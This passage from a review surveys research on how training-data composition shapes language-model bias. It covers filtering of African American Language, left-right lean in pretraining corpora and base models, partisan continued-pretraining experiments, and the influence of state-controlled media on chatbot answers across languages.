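Deas and colleagues tested whether AAL has the same problem with language, toxicity and quality filters. They ran 16 filters on pages from RedPajama-v2, half of them labelled AAL and half mainstream English. Thirteen filters, including the language and toxicity filters, gave the AAL pages lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions reward resemblance to Wikipedia, so filters that favor formal reference text don't always give AAL lower scores.

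However, the comparison used only pages that the dialect model labelled as AAL with a probability of at least 80%, and in C4 the annotators found AAL features in fewer than a third of such pages. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, some of the low scores are for keyword lists rather than for text in AAL.

A second test used African American Language (AAL) from transcribed conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Most filters scored the conversations highest, and 12 of the 16 scored tweets above lyrics. The filters are therefore most likely to keep everyday speech, the kind of AAL that is least common in web crawls. Because the test included no mainstream tweets or conversations for comparison, it can't show how much the dialect lowered the scores.

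### What filtering does to a model's grasp of dialect

In 2021, Xu and colleagues applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, after its pretraining. The methods made its output less toxic but also made it worse at predicting harmless tweets, especially tweets in African American Language (AAL) or with identity terms. One method doubled perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on harmless mainstream tweets and quadrupled it on tweets with words such as "gay". Human judges also found that the detoxified models wrote worse continuations of AAL tweets than of mainstream ones. None of the four methods filters the pretraining corpus, so the study is only indirect evidence about filters.

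Welbl and colleagues trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and on versions of it filtered with Perspective at several thresholds. The unfiltered model already predicted AAL tweets less well than White-aligned tweets (an average loss of 5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap. The unfiltered model predicted text about women and men equally well, but the filtered models were worse on text about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, the unfiltered model was best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering reduced performance most on that text.

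This is causal evidence that toxicity filters weaken a model's grasp of text by and about minorities, but the size of the effect in ordinary practice is less clear. The strictest filter removed every page that scored above 0.05 and kept only 22% of C4, whereas in experiments by Longpre and colleagues, a threshold of 0.3 kept 61%.

Filtering also benefited AAL speakers. Human raters scored the model's continuations of AAL tweets as less toxic after filtering, with the average falling from 0.11 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop was at least as large as for White-aligned tweets, though these figures are rough because each group had only 100 samples. More AAL in the corpus isn't always better for its speakers. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting AAL text without consent could harm speakers' privacy, and they cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that reply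 in mainstream English.

### How current models treat AAL

Whether a model associates a dialect's speakers with negative traits is a separate question from how well it predicts the dialect. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested for such associations with a method that Valentin Hofmann and colleagues had introduced for language models in 2024. They paired 260 tweets in AAL with mainstream English versions that had the same meaning. They presented these to ten open-weight models, including both base models and assistants, as the words of a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and measured the probability of adjectives such as "reliable" and "shady".

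On average, African American Language (AAL) made negative adjectives about 17% more likely and positive ones about 11% less likely. These effects are small, since changing a trivial detail, such as whether the person likes red or blue, shifted the probabilities almost as much. The consistency across models is more convincing. AAL made negative adjectives more likely in all ten models for roommates and in nine for neighbours.

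Abdullah and Orji also tested two Nigerian varieties of English and found that the models associated the most negative adjectives with the varieties they predicted worst. If unfamiliarity with a dialect causes prejudice against it, filters that remove the dialect would contribute to that prejudice. But the correlation of 0.92 comes from only four data points, one for each variety. And for Nigerian Pidgin, opposites such as "loud" and "quiet" became more likely by nearly the same amount, which looks more like difficulty processing the dialect than prejudice against it.

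*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six assistants on 17,479 tweets in African American Language (AAL). Given the first part of a tweet, all six tended to prefer a mainstream ending to the AAL one, particularly after double negatives such as "ain't nobody". Dialect may not explain all of this preference, because another language model wrote the mainstream versions, and models may find such text easier to predict than a person's tweet. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and C., 2026) reports that models link AAL to negative stereotypes more strongly when it appears next to a mainstream version. Fine-tuning reduced the bias for some traits, but less consistently in side-by-side comparisons.

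None of these experiments shows that filters caused the bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) calls models' poor handling of AAL a direct result of its scarcity in pretraining corpora, but the scarcity figures it cites are document counts. It also notes that reward models, which score answers during post-training, tend to give AAL lower scores, so some of the bias could enter at that stage.

Dodge and colleagues compared a corpus with a model's attitudes, though towards ethnic groups and not dialects. They asked a model trained on C4 questions such as whether an Arab or a Jewish woman was the bad driver. The model favoured Jewish people over Arabs, and C4 has the same slant. In paragraphs mentioning "Jewish", 73% of the emotionally loaded words were positive, compared with 66% for "Arab". Dodge and colleagues note that the link between the corpus and the model's answers is a correlation.

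No ablation has therefore tested whether the filters contribute to prejudice against AAL speakers. Welbl and colleagues came closest, but they measured prediction and toxicity, not attitudes to speakers. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Restoring the removed AAL would add ordinary writing by its speakers but also mockery, since the annotators in *Data Caricatures* found more stereotyped text among the pages that C4's word list removes. The effect could also be too small to detect, because the list removed only about 166,000 pages labelled AAL from a corpus of 395 million.

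## Political text in the corpus and political stances in the model

Chat assistants tend to give left-of-centre answers to political questions. Rozado gave 24 assistants eleven political orientation tests, ten times each, and most tests placed them left of centre. One exception, the Nolan Test, rated most of them as moderates. The Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports the same lean using four methods, one of which compares the assistants' wording with that of Republicans and Democrats in the US Congress. If this lean comes from pretraining, researchers should be able to find it in pretraining corpora and in base models.

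### Left- and right-leaning documents in four corpora

Ceron and colleagues randomly sampled documents from the training corpora of three model families. Pythia was trained on the Pile, Falcon 2 mainly on RefinedWeb, and Olmo 3 on Dolma 3 in pretraining and Dolmino 3 in midtraining. They drew 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from each of the other corpora, excluding code and mathematics sources, and then removed non-English text.

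Two mid-sized language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, labelled each document as left, right or neutral. Their instructions were to consider the wording (such as "estate tax" or "death tax"), the positions taken, and which aspects of an issue the document covered or left out. If one model labelled a document neutral and the other labelled it left or right, the left or right label was kept. If one labelled it left and the other right, Gemma's label was used.

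| Corpus | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |

The samples are large, so chance has little effect on these ratios. For Dolma 3, the 95% confidence interval is 1.73 to 1.82. Labelling errors have a larger effect. The researchers tested the two models on 2,923 news articles that people had rated for political slant. The models identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, usually because they labelled left-leaning articles as neutral. On a second set of documents, drawn from a training corpus, they identified 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones. If they miss documents at similar rates in Dolma 3, the true ratio is between 1.9 and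 2.3.

Neutral documents mislabeled as political are harder to correct for. The models gave a political label to 14% of the neutral news articles, and the second test set had no neutral documents. Most web pages have nothing to do with politics, so the rate must be much lower in the corpora, where the models labeled about 95% of documents neutral. But if even 1% of the neutral documents in Dolma 3 had a wrong political label, split evenly between left and right, removing them would raise the ratio from 1.77 to about 2.0. If the wrong labels were mostly "left", the true ratio would be lower.

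The neutral category also includes centrist and balanced political writing, so the ratios don't show how much moderate opinion the training data contains. Left- and right-leaning documents differ partly in subject. Both often discuss the federal government, climate and China, but minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing are more typical of the left-leaning documents, and taxation, guns and Christianity of the right-leaning ones.

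### Stance scores for corpora and models

A left-right label doesn't show what a document supports, so Ceron and colleagues also measured stances on eight policy issues. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether each document supported a policy, opposed it or did neither. The corpus's stance score is then

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where *S* is the number of documents in support and *O* the number opposed. In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it. The score is (839 − 217) / (839 + 217), or 0.59, which means that 79% of the documents that took a side were in favour. The table gives the scores that follow from the published counts for two of the corpora.

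| Policy | RefinedWeb: support / oppose | RefinedWeb score | Pile score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More environmental protection | 839 / 217 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 2,044 / 641 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Larger welfare state | 658 / 310 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 / 307 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 / 280 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
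| Law and order | 705 / 919 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | 287 / 689 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Free-market economic policy | 397 / 1,153 | −0.49 | −0.47 |

The lean is strong on the environment and civil rights but weak on migration and policing. A single left-right ratio hides this difference.

The researchers scored the models using their 239 voting-advice statements, collecting about 516,000 answers per model. Each statement counts for or against one or more of the eight policies. For example, agreeing that childcare should be free for at least three days a week counts as support for a larger welfare state. A model's score on a policy is the average of its answers, from −1 for constant opposition to 1 for constant support. Each model and each corpus has eight scores, which the researchers compared using Pearson's correlation. This is 1 if one set of scores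 rises in exact proportion to the other and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

| Base model and corpus | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 and Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 and Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia and the Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The paper reports an average correlation of 0.88, but this includes three post-trained versions of Olmo 3, which scored between 0.93 and 0.96. The four pairs in the table average 0.84. Pythia's result isn't statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to the many prompts to which it gave no usable answer.

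### What eight issues can establish

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The left usually supports four of the eight policies and usually opposes the other four. A model that gave the same mildly left-wing answer to everything, scoring 0.5 on the first four policies and −0.5 on the rest, would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb. That is slightly higher than the correlation for Falcon 2, which was trained on RefinedWeb. A high correlation therefore mostly shows that a model and a corpus lean the same way politically, and is only weak evidence of whether the model reproduces the balance of opinion on each issue.

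It also doesn't show that a model follows its own corpus in particular. RefinedWeb's and the Pile's scores are almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997. Falcon 2's correlation with RefinedWeb is 0.88, so its correlation with the Pile must be between 0.84 and 0.91. Using model families with separate datasets doesn't help much when the datasets' stances are so similar.

Using a language model to label the documents also introduces errors. GPT-5.4-mini's "support" and "oppose" labels were right 78% of the time on average, and 69% for law and order. The human annotators often disagreed too, especially about spending cuts. When a document is ambiguous, the labelling model's output may reflect its own stance, which the tested models may share for reasons unrelated to their corpora.

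Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used more questions and compared models with people as well as corpora. Their questions came from a survey about 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. In a case about limits on church gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic, 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats agreed with the court. The researchers searched five corpora for documents about each case and had Llama-3-70B rate each document from 1 (strongly against the decision) to 5 (strongly supportive). They also tested eight models' stances on each case 30 times.

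The answers of two post-trained versions of the first OLMo model had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with the scores of Dolma, the corpus they had trained on. These correlations are clearly above zero but much lower than those over eight broad issues. A correlation of 0.63 means the corpus's scores account for about 40% of the variation in the model's answers between cases.

Both OLMo models and GPT-4o gave answers significantly closer to three of the corpora than to any group of people surveyed. This helps rule out the possibility that they were just giving generic left-wing answers, which should have resembled those of Democrats. The pattern didn't hold for Llama-3-70B, whose correlation was 0.53 with RedPajama, an approximation of its corpus, and 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could be chance.

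However, GPT-4o's training data is unknown, and most of the other models also resembled corpora they hadn't trained on. As with Falcon 2, this suggests that the models resemble web text in general. The judge was also a Llama model, and its ratings had only a 0.68 rank correlation with a person's. All eight models had gone through post-training, so the study can't show when their political stances arose.

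Even the direction of some corpus stances depends on how researchers measure them. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 political topics in C4, using language models with different personas to label the text. It found a strong progressive lean on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but a fairly even balance on economic topics. A study of RefinedWeb and the Pile, by contrast, found that documents opposing free-market policies outnumbered supportive ones by almost three to one. The corpora differ, but the choice of questions and labelling method probably affects the results too. The lean on social issues is the safer finding because it appears in both studies.

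### Training models on partisan text

Researchers have to change the training text to find out whether political text causes political answers. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, did this with two older models, RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, and GPT-2, which continues text. They assembled left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning collections from both news sites and Reddit, six in all and similar in size. The centrist Reddit collection came from forums that weren't about politics. They removed hateful posts with a classifier because they wanted to test the effect of ordinary partisan writing. They then continued pretraining each model on each collection.

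The researchers measured the results with the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives an economic and a social score, each from −10 (left or liberal) to 10 (right or conservative). RoBERTa completed the sentence "I ___ with this statement", and they compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 wrote replies, which a separate classifier judged.

The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which changed RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points, compared with 0.64 for news. News had more effect on its economic score (0.90 points, compared with 0.61 for Reddit). Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because social media users discuss culture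 wars more, while news covers the economy more.

The team also divided each collection at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Most models trained on the later text ended up further from the centre than those trained on the earlier text, consistent with growing polarisation. But training RoBERTa for longer, or on more partisan text, didn't push it towards the extremes, and its economic score stayed near the centre.

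These experiments provide causal evidence, though the questionnaire is a rough measure. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on politically rich text changed models' scores no differently from fine-tuning on neutral text, so a shift after further training may have little to do with politics. This is less of a problem for Feng and colleagues, because left- and right-leaning text generally moved their models in opposite directions, which a general effect of further training wouldn't do. The sizes of individual shifts are more open to doubt.

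The researchers also fine-tuned each partisan version of RoBERTa on the same examples to detect hate speech and misinformation. The table gives their scores, where higher is better. The original RoBERTa scored 88.8 on misinformation.

| Further training text | Hate against Black people | Hate against LGBTQ+ people | Hate against Christians | Hate against white people | Misinformation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
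| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 86.2 | 88.6 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 85.1 | 87.8 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 86.9 | 86.0 |

The models trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hatred of Black and LGBTQ+ people, and those trained on right-leaning text were slightly better at detecting hatred of white people. When detecting misinformation, each side's models were stricter about the other side's media. For example, both right-leaning models failed to flag a false claim by Trump about record crime levels, while both left-leaning models failed to flag a false claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint, Michigan.

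Many of these differences are only a point or two, and overall hate speech scores varied by several tenths of a point between repeated runs. The drop in misinformation detection after training on right-leaning text is more certain. The results are valuable because the models' judgements changed on tasks that did not require a political opinion.

However, the models were trained on partisan text last and in large amounts, whereas political documents make up about 5% of a normal corpus. None of the studies here trained a model from scratch on a corpus with a different political balance.

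### The dispute over base models

On the Political Compass, the assistants that Rozado tested averaged −3.7 on the economic scale and −4.2 on the social scale. The five base models scored near the centre, and their answers were mostly indistinguishable from random ones. This suggests that the assistants' lean develops during post-training. He also fine-tuned one version of GPT-3.5 on 7.6 million tokens of left-leaning text and another on 6.8 million tokens of right-leaning text. Both scored where he intended, so a small amount of data late in training can determine a model's apparent politics.

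He doesn't consider this conclusive because many of the base models' replies were incoherent. He also points out that a political lean could come from the corpus but become visible only after post-training has taught a model to answer questions, even if the post-training is politically neutral.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) supports the view that post-training is responsible for models' political stances. It compared seven base models with their chat versions, from developers in the United States, France and China, and concluded that geopolitical bias enters during post-training. But attitudes towards countries may not arise in the same way as views on welfare or abortion. The study also used multiple-choice questions, which base models often answer according to the position of the options.

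In Olmo 3, by contrast, the base model already leaned the same way as its post-trained versions on all eight issues, though its stances were weaker and two weren't statistically significant. Its stances had a 0.92 correlation with those in Dolma 3, so Ceron and colleagues conclude that much of the match between corpus and model exists before post-training.

The two sets of results are compatible, because random answers affect the two measures differently. If a base model has a real stance of 0.5 on some issue but answers randomly 60% of the time, its measured score will be about 0.2, close to the centre. Rozado measured distance from the centre, which random answers reduce. A correlation stays the same if random answers shrink all eight scores in the same proportion, and averaging thousands of answers per issue makes weak stances easier to detect.

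*Large Means Left* (2025) compared models with German political parties and found that larger models lean further left. Models of different sizes in the same family usually share most of their training data, so the corpus alone is unlikely to account for the difference. More consistent answers from larger models might help explain it.

Evidence from Olmo 3 can't settle the dispute, however, because other language models wrote some of its midtraining text, and the base model may have picked up stances from them. The stances in Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 are nearly identical (a correlation of 0.994), so the correlations can't separate the effect of web text from that of midtraining. Testing Olmo 3 before midtraining would help separate the two.

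Pythia is a cleaner case because its corpus, the Pile, predates ChatGPT, but its results are the weakest. It had no significant stance on four of the eight issues, and it slightly favoured restricting migration, unlike its corpus. Falcon 2 is in between, with significant stances on six issues. Its main corpus contains little or no chatbot text, but it also trained on books and Reddit posts that the audit didn't cover.

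The evidence therefore suggests that at least some base models have weak political leanings, but it doesn't establish that the corpus is the main source of the stronger lean in assistants. Post-training could add a lean even without political text. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) describes reward models trained to score true statements above false ones. They also gave left-leaning statements higher scores, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly political, and simple word patterns didn't explain most of this lean.

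### Why corpora lean left when right-leaning sites are more open

Corpora don't lean right even though right-leaning news outlets are the least likely to block AI crawlers, mainly because blocking rates count sites, while a corpus reflects how much text each side publishes. Ceron and colleagues classed the 94 most visited US news outlets of 2019 by whether more of their rated articles leaned left or right, and found that 74 leaned left and 20 leaned right.

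In the 2025 count of robots.txt files, 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones blocked OpenAI's crawler. If these 94 outlets blocked it at those rates, about 59 of the 74 on the left and 19 of the 20 on the right would remain, reducing the ratio from 3.7 to 3.1. Some of the 74 are probably mainstream papers that other raters call neutral, and 58% of neutral outlets blocked the crawler. But even if all 74 blocked at that rate, 31 would remain, still well above the 19 on the right.

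The Pile, RefinedWeb and the older snapshots in Dolma 3 contain text collected before most of the blocking began. Dolma 3's ratio of 1.77 may be lower because blocking removed some left-leaning text, but it could also be due to different filtering.

News outlets don't fully explain the left lean, however. Articles from the 94 outlets made up about a third of the political documents in RefinedWeb and a fifth of those in Dolma 3, but only about 2% of those in Dolmino 3, which still leans left. The labels also cover much more than party politics. A page calling for renewable energy or equal pay can count as left-leaning even if it comes from a nonpartisan company or university. The count of left-leaning documents therefore doesn't measure how much text comes from partisan outlets that rarely block crawlers.

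Quality filters like GPT-3's may add to the lean, since school newspapers from more Republican areas scored lower. But a corpus can lean without such a filter, as RefinedWeb was filtered with simpler rules and still has a ratio of 2.27. Ceron and colleagues didn't measure an unfiltered crawl, so it's unclear how much of the lean existed before filtering.

### Why curation barely changes the direction of stances

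The stances in the four pretraining and midtraining corpora have an average correlation of 0.96, even though the developers used different sources and filters. All four corpora lean the same way on every issue. This is less surprising because a filter would have to favor one side heavily to reverse a stance. In RefinedWeb, supporters of environmental protection outnumber opponents by 3.9 to one, so a filter would have to keep opponents' pages at more than 3.9 times the rate of supporters' pages to change the sign of the score. For free-market policies, the factor is 2.9.

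Filters can treat different subjects and formats very unequally. FineWeb-Edu's filter, for example, kept text about science and technology at more than ten times the rate of text about social life. But people on both sides of an issue publish articles, blogs and comments about the same subject, so a filter that rewards style or topic probably affects both sides to a similar degree. The balance on migration is more fragile, because keeping one side's text at 1.2 times the rate of the other's would be enough to reverse it.

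A correlation can also stay high despite a sizeable political change. Suppose a filter removed 22% of the left-leaning documents on every issue in RefinedWeb. The ratio of left- to right-leaning documents would fall from 2.27 to 1.77, the same as in Dolma 3, but the new stance scores would still correlate at 0.98 with the old ones. Removing half of the left-leaning documents would reduce the correlation to about 0.57. The correlation of 0.96 therefore makes very lopsided filtering unlikely but is consistent with moderate effects.

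Other figures suggest that such moderate effects exist. Ceron and colleagues found that the older and newer corpora differed significantly in the strength of their stances on foreign policy and free markets. Their counts for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, give ratios of 2.8 for the pretraining corpus and 3.1 for the midtraining corpus. The midtraining ratio is almost twice that of Olmo 3, although the same institute developed both models.

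The corpora also vary more on narrower questions. Xu and colleagues found that Dolma, RedPajama and another web corpus, OSCAR, had similar stances on the 32 Supreme Court cases, but C4 and the Pile resembled them less. They suggest that differences in curation may be the reason. Chance could also contribute, since some cases had fewer than 100 usable documents even in Dolma.

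## State-controlled media in the training data

The political text in English corpora comes from so many writers that few publishers can do much to change its overall balance. A government that controls its country's media has more influence, because it can have many newspapers print the same text and can keep critical text offline. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues tested whether this influence reaches chatbots. They ran six studies, five about China and one covering 37 other countries. They don't consider any of the six decisive, but argue that state influence on training data best explains them all.

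### Official wording in Chinese web text

The researchers started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier work traced to scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body. The other contains about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping, and carries approved news.

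They compared these collections with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl. They scored pairs of documents by the cosine similarity of their five-word runs. If no run repeats within a document, this is the number of runs the two documents share, divided by the square root of the product of their total runs. A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. Two documents of equal length would match if they shared at least a fifth of their runs. A page containing a complete script would also match it if the page was no more than 25 times as long as the script. Two research assistants read pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

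Over 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents containing keywords for political leaders and institutions, 3.28% to 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about soccer or the weather matched at about the average rate. Waight and colleagues note that CulturaX has 41 times as many matching documents as documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. When they also counted copies of Wikipedia's text on other sites, using the same search method as for state text, the ratio was 12 to one.

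Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would remove few of them. Most matches weren't reprints of whole articles, and the researchers think that many contain standard official phrases that have spread across the Chinese internet. A page can repeat an official passage and be mostly about something else, so a match doesn't show that the page supports the government. But the two collections cover only part of what the state publishes, and a larger set of articles and broadcasts from state-run outlets matched more of the corpus.

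OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it in their models. The researchers selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web text. A completion counted if it differed from the original ending by less than 40% of its characters. With a limit of 20%, about half as many counted.

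The state phrases were harder to guess than the ordinary phrases, which suggests that models don't complete political slogans just because slogans are predictable. In a sample of CulturaX, only one ending occurred for 44% of the ordinary phrases but for just 6% of the state phrases, though some of the ordinary phrases were website disclaimers, which hardly vary. Slogans also appear on many kinds of pages, so completing one doesn't prove that a model was trained on a particular scripted article. The models could also complete some randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripted articles, which is better evidence that the articles themselves were in the training data.

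### Training on scripted and unscripted news

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions:

- One trained on scripted news articles.
- One trained on unscripted articles from Chinese newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length.
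- One trained on random Chinese web pages of similar length, after the researchers had removed pages that resembled state-coordinated media.

All three models and the original were then trained on the same set of about 6,700 instructions and answers, mostly in English, so that they could respond to questions. For each of 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, GPT-4o compared each model's answer with the original's and picked the one more favourable to China's government. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its answer was picked, so 50% would mean no change.

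The version trained on scripted news gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time after 6,400 training examples. Those examples contained at most 3.3 million tokens, a tiny amount for pretraining. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less.

The unscripted news is a useful comparison because scripted articles differ from random web pages in more than their authorship. They are news, often about politics, and written in the style of Chinese newspapers. Any of these differences could make a model more favourable to the government. The unscripted articles share most of these features, so the extra effect of the scripted articles probably comes from what the government put in the scripts. Comparing the two understates the effect of state control as a whole, because the state also controls the newspapers that published the unscripted articles. The articles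 were matched only roughly, on topics as broad as "local politics", so the scripted ones may still have covered more sensitive events.

The original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes to the question "Is China an autocracy?" Both models trained on news answered no, but the one trained on unscripted news described China as a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news described it as a democratic country. When asked whether local elections are fair, even the original model answered that they were "to a certain extent". The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, and some of those changes may have been small.

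The results were similar with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, and when GPT-4o rated each answer separately instead of comparing pairs. The effect was weaker when the researchers translated the instruction examples into Chinese. As in the experiments with partisan American text, the political material came last in training and in concentrated form, which tends to strengthen its effect. Waight and colleagues therefore present the results as evidence that state media could plausibly influence commercial models, and say they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training.

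### The same questions in Chinese and English

Training on scripted news in simplified Chinese changed answers most in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese. The effect was smaller in Korean, and English answers changed too. This suggested a way to test commercial models, whose training data the researchers couldn't change. If Chinese state media influences a model, its answers about China should be more favourable when the question is in Chinese than in English. In the mixture formula, the language of a question is a strong cue about who is writing, so a question in Chinese gives more weight to Chinese writers.

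The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. They then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese. The assistants chose the Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time on 70 questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on 191 questions about other countries. Some of the questions about other countries still got clearly more favourable answers in Chinese, and others in English.

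The researchers then used a larger set of questions and had language models judge the answers. The table shows how often the answer to the Chinese question was more favourable to China.

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable |
| --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Correcting these results with a sample of human judgements changed them little. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain.

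Researchers wrote all of these questions, and many were blunt, such as whether a leader was a dictator. The fifth study therefore used 822 real ChatGPT prompts in Chinese and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The models again answered more favourably in Chinese. This makes it more likely that ordinary users encounter the difference, but only an estimated 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in the ChatGPT collection began with a prompt about Chinese politics. About half of these prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay.

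### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media causes the difference in China, other countries with controlled media should show it too. The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so most text in the language probably comes from that country. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

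The less free a country's press, the more often the models' answers about its government, institutions and leaders were more favourable in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so.

The researchers tested whether the result could arise because models are more positive about everything in some languages. They asked about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages and generally didn't find the same pattern, although the languages of countries with less press freedom did produce somewhat more favourable answers about China. When they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the language of comparison, the main result held in every case except Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. It also held with other measures of media freedom.

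These checks make a general difference in tone an unlikely explanation, but the result is still a correlation across 37 countries, only ten of which are in the index's two lowest categories. Countries with little press freedom also differ in wealth, in how much people publish online and perhaps in how much they support their governments. Any of these could affect how people write about the government in the national language. The study is most convincing as a check on the Chinese results, for which the researchers have direct evidence about the training text.

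### Other explanations for the language gap

Chinese writing may be more favourable to China for reasons unrelated to scripted news, such as patriotism. This probably accounts for part of the gap, because even random Chinese web pages made Llama 2 more favourable to China, but it can't explain why scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news.

Even on the most affected subjects, only a minority of documents copy state text directly. Suppose 24% of the relevant Chinese text repeats state wording and is favourable 95% of the time, while the rest is favourable half the time. By the mixture formula, the model would answer favourably 0.24 × 0.95 + 0.76 × 0.5, or 61%, of the time. Without the state text, the figure would be 50%. The model's answers therefore depend heavily on the other three-quarters of the text, which the government also affects. Censors remove criticism, and people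 who expect censorship may not write it. The six studies don't separate the effect of text the state adds from the effect of text it removes. The distinction matters to developers because they can filter out scripted articles but can't recover criticism that nobody published.

Post-training could also contribute to the gap, as *It's the humans, not the data* concluded about geopolitical bias in general. For example, developers may train their assistants less thoroughly on political questions in Chinese than in English. The Llama experiment shows that changing the pretraining text can produce a pro-government slant even when the instruction training is the same, but not how much of the gap in GPT or Claude comes from pretraining text.

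Comparing a model's answers in two languages also can't reveal a slant that is present in both. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions, in English as well as Chinese. The state doesn't have to rely on training data to influence this model, because Chinese regulators have direct authority over the developer.

The researchers ran the main tests between late 2023 and early 2025, so the models in those results are now old. They repeated three of the studies on the newest models available when the article appeared in May 2026, and the main patterns held. *Cross-National Audit*, on the article's companion website, covers models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models still gave more favourable answers in the national languages of countries with less press freedom. Most of the new results use the average of six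 judges from five developers, so one judge's preferences are less likely to explain the pattern.

The new version also leaves out questions that a model refused to answer, whereas the original sent refusals to the judge like any other answer. This matters most for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused 33.6% of the questions, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5. If a model refuses the most sensitive questions, its remaining answers may misrepresent its slant.

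The newer models also complete more of the state phrases, according to *Memorization Evidence*, another part of the website. The size of this increase is uncertain because the newer models were explicitly told to continue the text without comment and could write up to four times as much, which gave them more chances to match because a match anywhere in the output counted. It is safer to compare state phrases with ordinary phrases within the same model, and in that comparison the models still completed state phrases more often.

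### State media beyond China

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured how much text from state media is in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2. They searched both corpora for pages from outlets listed in State Media Monitor, a database that rates each outlet's independence, and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. The outlets range from public broadcasters such as the BBC, which the database rates as independent, to Russia's RT, which the government controls.

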